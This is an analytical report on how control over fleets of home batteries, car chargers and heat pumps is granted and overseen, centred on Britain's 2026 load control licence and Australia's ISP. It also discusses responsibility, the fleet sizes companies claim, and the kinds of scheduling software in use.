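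The saving shrank even though forecast home battery capacity for 2050 rose from 27 GW in the draft to 35 GW in the final plan (Parker, *Consumers steal the show as AEMO launches 2026 ISP*, 2026). A likely reason is competition from large batteries, because each coordinated home battery is worth less when the grid has more large ones. Modo Energy's *The 2026 ISP brings more batteries, fewer VPPs* (2026) reports that the final plan has 40% more grid-scale battery capacity in 2030 than the draft and assumes that fewer households join virtual power plants. AEMO still expects just over half of small-battery capacity to be in a virtual power plant by 2050, so the lower participation may apply mainly to earlier years or to electric cars.

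The estimated saving of A$5.2 billion is about 5% of the A$106 billion that the plan expects companies and governments to invest in the grid by 2050. That saving is worth having, but the estimate fell by more than a quarter in six months, so it is weak evidence in an argument about who should control the devices. The saving also depends on households agreeing to take part. Energy Consumers Australia's *Consumers leading the clean energy transition, but further reform needed* (2026) describes uptake of coordination as low, consumers' scepticism as understandable, and the saving as conditional on greater trust.

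The saving also doesn't necessarily require a company to direct the batteries. IEEFA (2026), an energy think tank, asked AEMO to consider modelling devices coordinated by better tariffs. Passive batteries cut Victoria's record demand in January 2026, which suggests that simple signals can achieve part of the benefit. If tariffs could deliver most of it, the cost argument would support flexible devices but not central control of them. However, batteries on similar tariffs could all start at once.

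## The case that regulators grant control in pieces: Britain's load control licence

A third view is that regulators grant control over home devices, but late and in pieces. Companies begin by switching car chargers and batteries on and off under ordinary consumer contracts, without a regulator's approval. Some years later, a regulator decides which companies need permission and for what, and leaves the others alone until it knows more about the risks.

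Britain is the fullest test, because its government is creating a licence specifically for sending signals that change when home appliances use electricity. Once the licence is compulsory, sending these signals without a licence or an exemption will be an offence.

### Six years from the first consultation to a legal duty

The government first consulted on the remote control of smart appliances in 2022. The Energy Act 2023 provided the legal powers, and a consultation in 2024 proposed what a licence might cover. In December 2025, the energy department, DESNZ, published draft regulations. It announced its decisions on 7 August 2026, the same day Ofgem published *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), which explains how the regulator will issue and police the licences. Applications are due to open in March 2027, and the duty to hold a licence is due to start in March 2028.

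The timetable has slipped. DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES)* (2025) still scheduled licence applications to open by the end of 2026 when the department opened its consultation in December 2025. In August the department promised to put the regulations before Parliament in the autumn. Each House has to approve them under the UK Government's draft *Electricity Act 1989 (Load Control Licence) Regulations 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether ministers had laid the regulations by early December 2026, or what they decided about a set of exemptions that was open for comment until 7 September. Ofgem's consultation page for *Smart Secure Electricity Systems*, last updated on 7 August, mentions neither. No company needs a licence yet, and the exemptions could still change.

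The licence covers two activities. A load controller creates the signal that controls an appliance, or changes a signal to alter its effect. A flexibility service provider signs the contract with the household. An energy supplier that schedules its customers' car charging would normally do both.

The licence covers only private electric cars and their chargers, heat pumps and other electric heating, home batteries, and devices that control any of these. It excludes fridges, washing machines and public chargers. A company that contracts only with larger businesses would not need a licence as a service provider, because the government thinks such customers can look after themselves.

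### Instructions, constraints and incentives

DESNZ sorts the messages that reach an appliance into three groups, which are easiest to compare using a car charger.

**An instruction** sets the charger's schedule. The charger first reports which schedules it could follow. The company picks one, such as stopping until midnight and starting again at one, and the charger follows it unless a safety limit or the owner overrides it.

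**A constraint** sets a limit, such as drawing no more than 5 kilowatts between 5 and 7 p.m. The charger sets its own schedule within that limit.

**An incentive** is information, such as tomorrow's prices. The charger uses it to work out its own schedule.

In the government's view, instructions and constraints are load control signals under the Energy Act 2023. Incentives are not, because the appliance decides for itself what to do with them. DESNZ applied this distinction to a set of practical cases:

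| Case | Does the sender need a load controller's licence? | Government's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| An aggregator tells a car charger to stop until midnight and start at one | Yes | An instruction fixes how and when the appliance uses power |
| An aggregator limits an appliance to 5 kW between five and seven | Yes | The appliance has some choice, but the limit still shapes its use |
| An intermediary changes the power levels or times in a message before it arrives | Yes | The change alters what the appliance does |
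| A data platform sends out prices, weather or carbon figures without setting up the appliance to respond | No | Information may encourage a response but does not dictate one |
| A household links its appliance to its supplier's tariff data, and the appliance decides what to do | No | The supplier provides prices but no instruction or limit |
| A manufacturer's server makes that decision and sends the result to the appliance | No, if the proposed exemption takes effect | The server does send instructions, but only for the customer's benefit |
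| A telecoms company queues or reroutes messages | No | The delay serves the communications network and leaves the message's effect unchanged |
| A manufacturer sends a software update that leaves the appliance's response to signals unchanged | No | The update neither creates nor changes a control signal |

The list does not include software updates that change how an appliance responds. One respondent had asked the government to license updates as well.

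The legal distinction depends on who sets the schedule, which makes no difference to the grid. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each start at midnight, demand rises by 700 MW, whether a company sent the instruction or each charger set its own schedule from a tariff. There is still a practical reason to regulate the company. It can change its instructions the next day or send them by mistake, whereas a supplier that only publishes prices can't make any particular charger start. The regulator therefore has someone to hold responsible when a company sends the instructions.

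The distinction is weaker when the supplier knows what the chargers will do. A supplier that offers electric car owners cheap electricity from midnight expects them to charge then. DESNZ's data platform does not need a licence, partly because it has no information about how appliances are likely to respond, but the department does not apply that condition to the supplier's tariff data.

Earlier versions of the policy were broader. In 2024 the government suggested that the licence could cover shifting an appliance's use in response to time-of-use tariffs, since this could benefit suppliers. In *Smart Secure Electricity System (SSES) Programme*, the law firm CMS read the December 2025 draft as covering a supplier whose price signal prompts a home energy system to pause a car's charging. Under the August 2026 decisions, the licence would not cover a price signal alone.

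The government also dropped a clause about controlling when a signal is sent. It reasoned that a signal contains its own times, so whoever writes it sets the timing, and that licensing a decision not to send a signal would make little sense. A company that only passes on messages could therefore hold back an instruction to stop charging without needing a licence, even though the chargers would keep running.

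### Why companies wanted a narrower licence

Of the 31 respondents who commented on the draft definition of a load controller, 14 agreed with it, 11 disagreed and 6 were neutral. According to DESNZ, most accepted that load controllers should hold a licence, but several thought the definition was too broad.

Their main complaint was that the draft would have made some manufacturers load controllers because they run ordinary product features on their own servers. One such feature plans a home battery's operation around tomorrow's weather and the owner's tariff, which is what the owner bought the battery to do. Several respondents wanted the licence to cover only control that helps to balance the grid, eases the load on its wires or serves companies such as suppliers and generators.

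Manufacturers would also have faced two sets of rules, one for the product and one for the service. Some respondents warned that manufacturers might remove smart features to avoid the licence, which would leave customers worse off and slow the growth of flexible demand. Others said that companies facing criminal liability had to be able to tell whether the law applied to them. They asked, for instance, whether it would cover a company that sends a load controller a desired pattern of demand but never contacts an appliance.

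Suppliers already hold a licence to sell electricity, so they objected to proving the same things twice. Ofgem agreed to waive the load control licence's financial conditions for them, and its consumer protection conditions where the supplier offers load control as part of a household tariff. Consumer groups feared gaps in protection, and one company without a supply licence complained that the waivers would favour suppliers. The waivers do not cover cyber security or grid stability.

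Respondents were divided on further exemptions, with 12 in favour and 10 against. Opponents said that each new exemption could leave a gap in accountability. Of the 33 responses to Ofgem's parallel consultation, 18 came from organisations that would need a licence and so had a direct interest in the outcome.

The complaint about ordinary features is persuasive for a single battery but less so for a manufacturer's whole fleet. Moving one battery's calculations from a chip in the garage to a server changes nothing for the grid. But a faulty calculation on a server can reach every battery in the fleet at once, whereas batteries that calculate locally could share the same mistake only if they ran the same software.

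### The exemption for control that serves only the household

The government largely accepted the industry's complaint and proposed an exemption called Class C. It applies to companies that control appliances only to benefit the consumer, and not to provide services to network operators or wholesale traders.

Purpose is hard to prove, so DESNZ set out two tests that a regulator can check. A company loses the exemption if it trades in the wholesale market or sells flexibility to NESO or a local network company, even if no one can show that the deals involve the appliances it controls. It also loses the exemption if it has a contract with a company that does either, for the use of those appliances. Energy suppliers routinely trade in the wholesale market, so they could almost never qualify.

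A battery manufacturer whose servers scheduled 200,000 home batteries around their owners' tariffs, with each battery able to supply 5 kilowatts, would be directing up to 1,000 MW without needing a licence. It would need one if it then signed a contract allowing an aggregator to sell the batteries' flexibility to NESO, even if the batteries and software stayed the same.

DESNZ argues that there is less reason to oversee control that serves only the household, because the licence exists to bring wider benefits to the electricity system. This explains why the exempt companies matter less to the government's plans for flexibility, but it doesn't show that they pose less risk to the grid. The department says such control differs "in purpose and effect" from flexibility that supports the system, but 200,000 batteries that start charging together put the same strain on the grid whatever their purpose.

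DESNZ also says the exemption brings the licence back to what the department intended in 2024. That is only partly convincing, because the 2024 proposals suggested that responding to time-of-use tariffs could require a licence, and a manufacturer that schedules batteries around such tariffs would now be exempt.

The proposed exemption has no size limit or conditions. Manufacturers would still have to meet product rules. From 31 December 2027, home batteries and car chargers that go on sale in Britain must meet minimum technical standards for smart functions. Those standards apply to each appliance, however many the manufacturer controls.

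Class C could also discourage manufacturers from offering their fleets to NESO. A company avoids the costs of a licence if its batteries follow household tariffs, but has to pay them if it offers the same batteries to NESO. The payments for flexibility may well outweigh those costs for a large company, but a small one might decide not to offer its batteries.

### Exempting the smallest companies

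The government is considering a further exemption based on size. Its internal analysis found that the licence could cost some small companies more than 10% of their revenue. The application fee is only £1,100 to £1,650, and most of the cost would come from cyber security, governance and reporting. DESNZ estimated that just answering Ofgem's requests for information would cost a company £7,000 to £24,000 a year, and most respondents doubted that this estimate was high enough.

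DESNZ asked for views on four possible thresholds. They would count appliances at their rated capacity, and the department gave rough equivalents for each:

| Threshold | Car chargers | Heat pumps | Other appliances of 5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 130 | 260 | 200 |
| 5 MW | 750 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 10 MW | 1,500 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 35 MW | 5,250 | 10,500 | 7,000 |

The exemption could cover load controllers alone, or service providers too. If it covered both, customers of the smallest providers would lose the licence's consumer protections. The government could also decide against any exemption, or require exempt companies to hold a basic cyber security certificate.

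DESNZ expects an incident at one small load controller to have local and short-lived effects. That is probably right for a single company with customers all over Britain, but the department acknowledges that it may be wrong if most of a company's 7,000 batteries are in one town. It considered withholding the exemption where appliances are clustered, but decided this rule was too complicated for the first phase of the licence.

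The department's assessment also considers one company at a time. Thirty companies just below the 35 MW threshold could together control more than 1,000 MW without a licence. They would threaten the grid only if their appliances changed their power use at the same time, which could happen if the companies followed similar tariffs or rented the same control software. Thresholds for single power stations have the same problem, but here the exempt unit is a company with thousands of appliances. DESNZ says it is uncertain how much load small companies manage, so nobody can yet tell whether the exempt total would be large.

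### What a licensed company must do

A load controller's cyber security duties depend on whether it controls at least 300 MW, equivalent to about 60,000 home batteries of 5 kW each. If Parliament passes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the government expects to designate companies at or above this level as operators of essential services, a legal category with its own security regulations. DESNZ's *Large Load Controllers Tier 1 Cyber Assessment Framework and associated guidance* bases the security standard for these companies on the one for the rest of the electricity sector.

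Smaller load controllers would have to meet a separate standard under the licence. They would have 18 months from March 2028, until September 2029, to show that they comply. An independent reviewer would check them every year. Ofgem had also planned inspections but dropped them for now, partly because respondents said site visits would reveal little about a service that runs in the cloud.

Several respondents told Ofgem that megawatts are a poor measure of cyber risk. They also pointed out that the risk can come from how several companies' systems interact, so checking each company separately could miss it. Ofgem noted both concerns and replied that its job was to carry out the government's policy. From the second year, however, an industry security group will help Ofgem by analysing all the companies' risk data together.

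It is unclear whether the 300 MW rules would apply to a large manufacturer under Class C. Ofgem expects the government to designate companies after they receive a licence, and an exempt manufacturer would not have one.

Another condition, the load control check, requires a company to consider, before it sends instructions, what they could do to the appliances and to the wider electricity system. The company must use trustworthy data and look for irregularities. If a price feed wrongly showed a price of zero, and the company's software was about to start 50,000 chargers in the same minute as a result, a working check should catch the error.

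Of the 25 respondents who commented on the check, 14 supported the draft, 6 opposed it and 5 were neutral. Critics said its reference to "unintended or adverse consequences" was too vague, and that a load controller often can't see the condition of the local wires or what other companies are doing. DESNZ kept the check but said companies would have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks and would not be responsible for matters beyond their control. It has promised guidance and has asked companies what checks they already use.

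This concession is fair to each company, but two aggregators in the same street could both pass the check and still push the voltage back and forth, with neither knowing enough to foresee the problem. Taft warns about this kind of conflict between controllers that cannot observe one another.

Industry codes could fill the gap. The licence will require load controllers to join the Grid Code and its equivalent for local networks, which set technical rules for everyone who uses the wires. The government has deliberately left the bodies that run the codes to decide which rules will apply to load controllers, with help from NESO and the local network companies. In August 2026, officials were still reviewing the existing codes to find out what needed to change.

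### Approving a company without approving an amount

An applicant tells Ofgem who owns it, shows that its directors are fit and proper, and explains how it will fund itself. It submits plans for its first two years, evidence of its cyber security, and a statement of how it intends to comply with the requirements on grid stability. The only question on the form about how much power it will control is whether the figure is above or below 300 MW, although the two-year plans may give Ofgem a better idea.

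Ofgem's draft licence does not limit that power either. It authorises the company to provide load control to premises anywhere in Great Britain and the surrounding waters. A company that controls 20 MW when it receives its licence could grow to 2,000 MW under the same terms, though it would face stricter security rules from 300 MW. Ofgem adapted the text from the licence for companies that sell electricity to customers. A power station's licence does not need to cap its output because its connection agreement does, but a fleet has thousands of household connections, and none of them limits the total.

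The licence would also be hard to withdraw from a company that had done nothing wrong. Ofgem would have to give at least 25 years' notice, and could not give it until the licence was ten years old. It could revoke a licence much sooner if a company went bankrupt, lied in its application, or failed to obey an enforcement order or pay a penalty. Fleet size is not among the grounds for revocation, but Ofgem can change a licence's conditions, so it could add a limit later.

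Ofgem will ask load controllers each year how much load they control and through which kinds of appliance. It can then add up the licensed total, but only after companies have built their fleets. That total will leave out exempt manufacturers and appliances that follow tariffs on their own.

A company could receive a licence without a decision from Ofgem. If the regulator has not decided on a complete application within nine months, the law will treat the licence as granted. Ofgem at first opposed this because it wanted time to understand the risks of a new market. It changed its mind after companies warned that they might have to shut down working services in March 2028 if it fell behind on applications. Companies that apply in the first three months will now get a decision or a deemed licence before the duty begins.

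Ofgem is confident that it can process every application in time, so deemed licences may be rare. They still fit awkwardly with the idea of an explicit grant, which a regulator has to make knowingly. Ofgem knowingly chose the nine-month rule, but it would not have finished assessing a company that received a licence under that rule.

An ordinary licence counts as an explicit grant of control because it permits a named company to control named kinds of appliance. It approves the company as fit to do so but doesn't limit how much demand the company can control. The government's 2030 target for flexible demand sets a total without approving any company. Neither the licence nor the target specifies how much of that total each company may control.

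### Whether the licence answers the claim that nobody approves

On one reading, the licence refutes the claim that control passes without approval. The government identified a risk to grid stability, consulted in public for years and decided who would need permission. A company that directs a fleet of devices on behalf of traders or network operators will have to apply to a regulator, obey its conditions and report what it controls. Britain is now building a single scheme for at least some of these controls, instead of adding them one programme at a time, which is what Taft and De Martini feared.

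The duty to hold a licence will take effect after the first fleets are running, but before most of the expected capacity exists if growth follows NESO's modelling. In that modelling, most of the flexibility that home appliances and cars could offer by 2030 did not yet exist in 2024.

Existing fleets support the opposite reading. Companies were controlling appliances before any licence was available, and their customers had come to rely on them. Ofgem accepted deemed licences largely because stopping existing services would have harmed businesses and confidence in the market. It can still refuse an application within nine months, but it is harder to refuse a company that already manages thousands of homes than one that has yet to start.

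The licence also leaves out appliances that respond to prices by themselves, and Class C would leave out many that a manufacturer schedules. For example, a supplier needs a licence to schedule its customers' cars to avoid expensive hours, but nobody needs one if the cars follow a cheap night tariff on their own. It is unclear how much of Britain's flexibility these exclusions cover. NESO expects most of the new flexibility to come through the wholesale market, but that includes both licensed and unlicensed control.

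The licence is therefore fairly good evidence against the claim that control passes without approval, but only for orchestrated fleets that serve the market or the grid. It does not cover passive devices, manufacturers' fleets under the proposed exemption, or the combined effect of all the companies. How much these omissions matter depends partly on whether publishing a price can count as exercising authority.

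Other measures may cover some of what the licence leaves out. DESNZ's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), a set of factsheets from 4 November, includes one on an "asset visibility installer obligation". The name suggests that installers would have to report the equipment they fit, which could help NESO estimate the number of passive batteries. This would improve its forecasts but would not limit what the batteries do.

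The Grid Code would probably be the right place for a limit on how quickly fleets may change their demand, like the one Dutch operators proposed for large generating units. The limit could apply to all licensed load controllers, making it the closest thing to a rule for their combined effect. Manufacturers exempt from the licence would not have joined the code through it, so the limit would need another legal route to reach them.

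## Who decides when a million devices act: influence, control and authority

Britain will license a company that schedules its customers' car chargers but not a supplier that only publishes prices, though either can change how much electricity the country uses at midnight. Whether this distinction is sensible depends on which of three things people mean by controlling the grid.

Suppose 200,000 chargers start at once, each drawing 7 kW, for a total of 1,400 MW. The chargers have *influence* because their combined demand changes what power stations have to do. Someone has *control* if they can steer the total, for example by moving it from midnight to three in the morning. *Authority* means others have to accept a decision or plan around it, rightly or not.

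A cold evening strongly influences the grid, though nobody controls it. A manufacturer has control if it can reprogram its batteries, even if it has never done so and has therefore had no influence yet.

### Planning around a decision and having to obey it

Accepting a decision is different from planning around it, but the claim that control builds up without approval tends to blur the difference. Philosophers define authority more strictly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains. A body has *de facto* authority if people generally obey its commands because many of them believe it has the right to give them. It has normative authority if it actually has that right.

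In the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's influential account, such a command gives people a reason to act, whatever it tells them to do, and excludes some, but not all, of the reasons they would otherwise have weighed. Suppose NESO instructs a power station to cut its output by 100 MW. The station's engineers may think that another plant should do it, but that opinion no longer counts. A danger to their staff still would.

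An aggregator's schedule does not bind NESO in this way. If 200,000 cars start charging at one in the morning, NESO finds power for them because the frequency would otherwise fall. It plans around the schedule much as it plans around the temperature. The accumulation argument defines algorithmic authority as automated decisions that others have to plan around, so it describes something weaker than authority in Raz's sense. The argument still supports a more modest claim, that some companies may have gained control that no regulator granted, while the system operator keeps its authority.

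Companies have a kind of authority over their own customers, who agree to let them choose the charging hours within limits. But each household can consent only for its own car. Even together, the 200,000 households can't agree to a 1,400 MW swing on behalf of everyone else on the grid.

Regulators' silence about a growing fleet of electric cars does not amount to consent under the conditions set by the philosopher A. John Simmons. He holds that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, if it is clear how and when to consent, and if the consequences of refusing would not be too harsh. The usual example is a chairman who proposes a meeting, asks the board for objections and hears none. Ofgem's rule that a licence application succeeds if it is still undecided after nine months comes close to this, since the deadline is public and both sides know what silence means.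 But when a fleet grows by a few thousand cars a month, nobody has put a proposal to the regulator, and there is no date by which it has to object.

A company could also gain what philosophers call theoretical authority, the kind a doctor has when a diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something. In June 2026, Kraken (2026), a software company that grew out of the British supplier Octopus Energy, announced a partnership with the equipment maker Schneider Electric to offer local network companies new "visibility and control over the network". If a network company's engineers come to rely on such software to know what their wires can carry, the software's supplier will have this kind of authority over them. Relying on it may be sensible, but Kraken also schedules home devices, so its estimates of network capacity could affect how much of that capacity those devices can use.

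### Four questions for four kinds of fleet

Four questions help show how much control anyone has over a fleet. Does anyone choose the total? Can anyone change it? Must the system operator adapt to it? Who can withdraw the devices?

| Fleet | Who chooses the total? | Who can change it? | Must the operator adapt? | Who can withdraw the devices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive home batteries | Nobody | Households through their settings, retailers through their prices | Yes | Each household, for its own battery |
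| Chargers that follow a tariff by themselves | Nobody, though the supplier can often predict it | The supplier, by changing its prices | Yes | Each household, by changing tariff or settings |
| Devices that a platform schedules | The platform, within customers' limits | The platform, at short notice | Yes | The household, the supplier that hired the platform, or the device's manufacturer |
| Devices that a manufacturer can update | Nobody, in normal use | The manufacturer, for every device online | Only if an update changes what the devices do | The household, by disconnecting the device from the internet |

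The accumulation claim is weakest for passive batteries. They influenced the grid, since they cut record demand in Victoria in January 2026 and AEMO had to forecast them. But no company had much control over them, because none chose the size of the cut or could have doubled it that evening.

A supplier has limited control over chargers that follow its tariff. It can delay most of them by moving the start of its cheap rate from midnight to 1 a.m. But it can't order a 300 MW reduction at 12:20 a.m., and its contracts may require it to warn customers before it changes the price.

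Platforms, meaning companies whose software schedules devices for energy suppliers or for their own customers, fit the claim best. Kraken (2025) says that when a driver plugs in a car, its system waits and charges it during the cheapest and greenest hours of the night. The platform therefore chooses when the fleet draws power, and for now it needs no licence to do so. This is close to the case on which the accumulation argument depends, in which a company shifts a fleet's power use at its own discretion and the operator has to adjust. But adjusting forecasts is part of the operator's ordinary job, and some of these devices also take part in the Balancing Mechanism, where NESO decides whether to call on them.

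Kraken shares this control with device manufacturers. It usually reaches a car or charger through the manufacturer's servers, so a manufacturer could remove its devices from the fleet by closing the connection. Kraken's engineers want devices to check commands themselves and to work with other servers if the original ones fail. This would protect owners when a manufacturer goes out of business, but it might also make it harder for manufacturers to stop a command they thought was dangerous.

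Manufacturers are harder to classify because the same company can be a platform for some customers and hold unused control over the rest. Tesla's *1 Million Powerwalls Installed Worldwide* (2025) reports that only one in four owners of its home battery had joined a virtual power plant (VPP). The rest run their batteries on their own settings, but Tesla can still send them new software. Some inverter makers can reach much larger fleets in the same way.

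### Many hands

If nobody chooses the total, it may seem that nobody is responsible for it. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it.

Suppose 100,000 home batteries start charging at 11 a.m., when a retailer's free hours begin, and the grid's frequency drops sharply. The retailer chose the time. The manufacturer shipped batteries that start at full power without a random delay. Installers left that setting unchanged, and households chose the tariff.

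Thompson applies two ordinary tests of responsibility: whether the result would have happened without what a person did (the causal test), and whether the person could have done otherwise (the volitional test). Under the volitional test, ignorance or compulsion excuses a person only within limits. No household passes the causal test, because the drop would have been practically the same with 99,999 batteries instead of 100,000.

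The retailer might argue that a rival would have offered the same free hours. Thompson rejects this excuse because it would clear every other company too, leaving nobody responsible. Thompson suggests describing the result more narrowly. A drop in frequency has thousands of causes, but the fact that every battery of this make started in the same second can be traced to whoever left out the delay.

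Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which none of the people involved is responsible for the result, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The batteries look like a case of fragmentation, since the retailer is responsible for the batteries acting in the same hour and the manufacturer for their abrupt start. That weakens the accumulation argument a little, because somebody may still be responsible for parts of a total that nobody approved.

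Thompson concedes that the harm can exceed the combined blame that individuals fairly bear. Thompson's remedy is to appoint particular people in advance to oversee the whole arrangement. They must watch how it works and change it or recommend changes, and they take the blame if they fail to. Overseers need both independence and knowledge, but Thompson admits that these conflict, because the people who know an organisation best tend to depend on it.

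The grid has this difficulty. NESO is independent of the platforms but sees little of their fleets, while the platforms know their fleets but earn money from them. In *A Practical Introduction to Common Grid Architecture Techniques* (2024), the GridWise Architecture Council, which the US Department of Energy set up, expects a "society" of devices and organisations to share responsibility for managing the grid. Devices can't share responsibility under Thompson's tests. A charger can only do what its program allows, so no person holds any responsibility assigned to it.

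Some American states have put a utility in charge. In Vermont, Green Mountain Power owns nearly 9,000 Powerwalls in customers' homes, and the state commission regularly reviews and approves the programme, according to Tesla's *How Utilities Are Deploying Powerwalls to Deliver Customer Resilience and Grid Services*. This makes it clear who is responsible if the fleet malfunctions. Nevada's regulator made a similar choice on 11 August 2026, when it approved payments for home devices but limited the role of independent aggregators. Utility Dive's *Virtual Power Plants* quotes one party to the case, which complained that the decision gave up customer choice and innovation.

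### How large the fleets are

The companies publish large figures for their fleets, but they count different things. Kraken reported more than 270,000 home devices and 1.7 GW in March 2025. In July, Kraken (2025) reported a total of over 500,000 devices and over 2 GW. In December, Kraken (2025) announced 5.7 GW, less than half of it in homes.

Sunrun (2026) gives a total of 16.8 GW for its joint plan with Tesla and Renew Home. A footnote explains that this adds the rated power of installed batteries to the demand that heating and cooling systems could shift for one hour. Martucci (2026) reports in *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant* that Renew Home, which manages the thermostats, has since become Everyday Electric.

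| Fleet | Date | Size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken, home devices | December 2025 | 2.5 GW | Controllable cars, heat pumps and other home devices |
| Kraken, generation and large batteries | December 2025 | 3.2 GW | Power stations and grid-scale storage that its software runs |
| Tesla, all Powerwalls | September 2025 | 6.7 GW | One million batteries in 30 countries, whether or not in a VPP |
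| Sunrun, Tesla and Renew Home together | June 2026 | 16.8 GW | Rated battery power plus potential shifts in heating and cooling |

The rows overlap because Tesla's American batteries also appear in the joint total. Several of the fleets are also spread over many separate grids. Industrial News' *1KOMMA5° announces 500MW virtual power plant capacity milestone* reports that the German company claims Europe's largest residential VPP, with 500 MW, although Kraken claims five times as much worldwide. No regulator sets a common way of counting, so several companies can each call themselves the largest.

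The 16.8 GW figure is also hard to reconcile with Wood Mackenzie's estimate that all VPPs in North America total 37.5 GW, most of it outside homes. The most likely explanation is that many of the devices are connected but not enrolled in any programme. The three companies say they could immediately offer a little over 1 GW in the region of PJM, the largest American grid operator. Their announcement lists customers' enrolment and permission among the risks.

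Even enrolled devices can't always deliver the headline figure. Kraken's 1.7 GW is about 6.3 kilowatts per device, close to the full rating of a car charger, but a platform can only delay cars that would otherwise be charging. If one car in ten would be charging at six in the evening, delaying that tenth would cut demand by about 170 MW. This may explain much of the gap between Kraken's figure and NESO's modelling, which attributes only 0.2 GW to cars that shifted their charging in 2024.

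The fleet's rated power is a better guide to potential harm. At two in the morning, most of the cars may be plugged in and waiting to charge, and a faulty instruction could start nearly all of them charging. A fleet that helps modestly at the evening peak can therefore pose a much larger risk overnight.

### How much power they have moved

Home batteries have the best record. Tesla's *What Is a Virtual Power Plant?* reports that homes with Powerwalls supplied nearly 500 MW of the 535 MW that California's virtual power plants delivered in July 2025. In Puerto Rico, Tesla's fleet supplied 40 to 50 MW during emergencies. The first test in the US Virgin Islands drew 1 MW from hundreds of batteries, according to the Virgin Islands Energy Office's *Powerwalls Become a Power Plant*.

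Basenor's *Tesla VPP Dispatches 500 MW to California Grid During Heatwave* (2026) relays a post by Elon Musk about a further event in September 2026, in which about 69,000 homes supplied more than 500 MW. Basenor sells Tesla accessories, so this is weak evidence. If the figures are right, each home supplied an average of about 7 kW, roughly the average rating of one Powerwall. Some homes have several, but the figures still suggest that enrolled batteries mostly deliver when someone calls on them, and that enrolment limits the total supply more than the batteries' response does.

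UK Power Networks, which runs the local wires in London and the south-east and east of England, buys flexibility a day ahead. Its *From UK-first to established market* reports that it had bought a record 11 gigawatt-hours through more than 500 auctions. That is an average of about 22 megawatt-hours per auction, roughly what 3,000 car chargers use in an hour.

Most of these examples fit the view that regulators grant control in pieces. California's batteries responded to state programmes, and UK Power Networks chose how much to buy. Tesla's *Virtual Power Plants Worldwide* explains that the grid operator declares an emergency, and Tesla's software then prepares the batteries and updates their actions every few seconds.

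Discretionary control is more common and harder to measure. A platform that shifts car charging to cheap hours does so every night, without waiting for an operator to request it. Kraken's engineers estimate that this saved 8,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year, but they don't say how much power it shifts on a typical night. The claim that control accumulates without approval therefore rests mainly on discretionary cases, which are measured less well than those where somebody had granted control.

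Control of scheduling software may also be more concentrated than electricity supply, because competing suppliers can rent the same software. Kraken's engineers wrote in March 2025 that the company managed about half of Britain's grid-scale batteries, as well as home devices. E.ON Next, a competitor of Octopus, has adopted the same Kraken platform for its customers' devices, and Industrial News reports that over 200,000 British drivers already used it. But Kraken also lets its clients use other companies' scheduling software, so they need not depend on Kraken's.

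### What the software decides

Some commercial fleets follow a fixed rule. In one programme, Tesla discharges customers' batteries when the wholesale price passes $200 per megawatt-hour, according to Tesla's *Energy Support*. It does this only between four and nine in the evening, from May to October, for at most two hours at a time and 35 times a summer. People chose every number in that rule. The software only checks the price, so anyone with a good price forecast can predict what the batteries will do. The drawback is that a small price rise, from $199 to $201, can trigger the whole fleet.

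Other schedulers use optimisation, in which people set a goal and limits and the software calculates the best schedule. For one car, let *p(t)* be the forecast price of electricity in hour *t* and *x(t)* the energy the car takes in that hour. The software picks the values of *x(t)* that minimise the total cost, the sum of *p(t)* × *x(t)*. The values must add up to the energy the driver needs by morning, and none can exceed what the charger can supply in an hour.

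A car that needs 14 kilowatt-hours from a 7-kilowatt charger must charge for two hours. If the forecast prices for the four hours from midnight are 10, 8, 7 and 9 pence per kilowatt-hour, the software chooses the hours starting at one and two o'clock, at a cost of £1.05. With 100,000 identical cars, demand jumps by 700 MW at one and falls back at three.

A platform can avoid this surge because it schedules all the cars together. If it limits the fleet to 350 MW, charging spreads over all four hours and the average cost rises to £1.19 per car, which adds £14,000 a night across the fleet. Chargers that each follow a tariff on their own cannot impose such a limit. The platform therefore has the most control and is best placed to prevent a surge, but it needs a reason to spend the money.

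Northern Powergrid, a local network company, ran a small trial with Octopus in which it forecast the load at a few substations and raised its charges for the busy hours. Octopus's software then scheduled customers' devices around those charges, wholesale prices and customers' preferences. Peak load fell by 20%, according to the Asia Clean Energy Forum's *Smart from the Start* (2026). The method has so far been used only in that trial, whereas Kraken already schedules cars commercially around price and carbon.

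With learned forecasts, a program trained on past data predicts when a driver will come home or how much the solar panels will produce, and the optimiser works from that prediction. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out decisions, receives a score for each result and gradually learns which decisions score higher. People decide how to score the results, for example by rewarding savings and penalising an empty battery, but nobody writes the rules for which action to take in each situation.

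Outsiders can't easily tell which of these a company uses. Kraken says it coordinates devices "using AI", and 1KOMMA5° calls its software Heartbeat AI. Either label could describe an ordinary optimiser that uses a learned forecast, or a program that learns the whole schedule. Researchers have tried reinforcement learning on home batteries and heating mainly in simulations and small trials, and it is unclear how much any large commercial fleet relies on it.

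### Whether learning changes the answer

Reinforcement learning makes it less clear that anyone chooses the total. Somebody at Tesla or its partners picked $200, but with this method a company would pick only the score the system is trained to maximize, and training would determine the hour at which 100,000 batteries discharged. In that respect, the platform would start to look like a collection of passive devices. It would still have control, because it could change the score, cap the fleet or switch the program off.

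A fleet run by a trained scheduler might be harder for the system operator to predict, because the operator relies on past behaviour and retraining can change that behaviour from one day to the next. An optimiser with fixed code can also surprise the operator if the company changes the optimiser's goal or loses a large customer. In both cases, sending the operator a schedule in advance would help more than using simpler software, and a company can do that however it produces the schedule.

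Rival fleets could also start to act alike, even without learning. Any two companies that minimise cost against the same wholesale prices will favour the same hours. For now, their schedules probably differ a little because their forecasts do. One company might expect the cheapest hour at one o'clock and the other at two. As both forecasts improve, they should agree more often, and the schedules would become more alike. If both companies buy the same forecast, one wrong price in it could move both fleets at once. This is an inference from how the schedulers work. Measuring the effect would require comparing rival fleets on the same nights.

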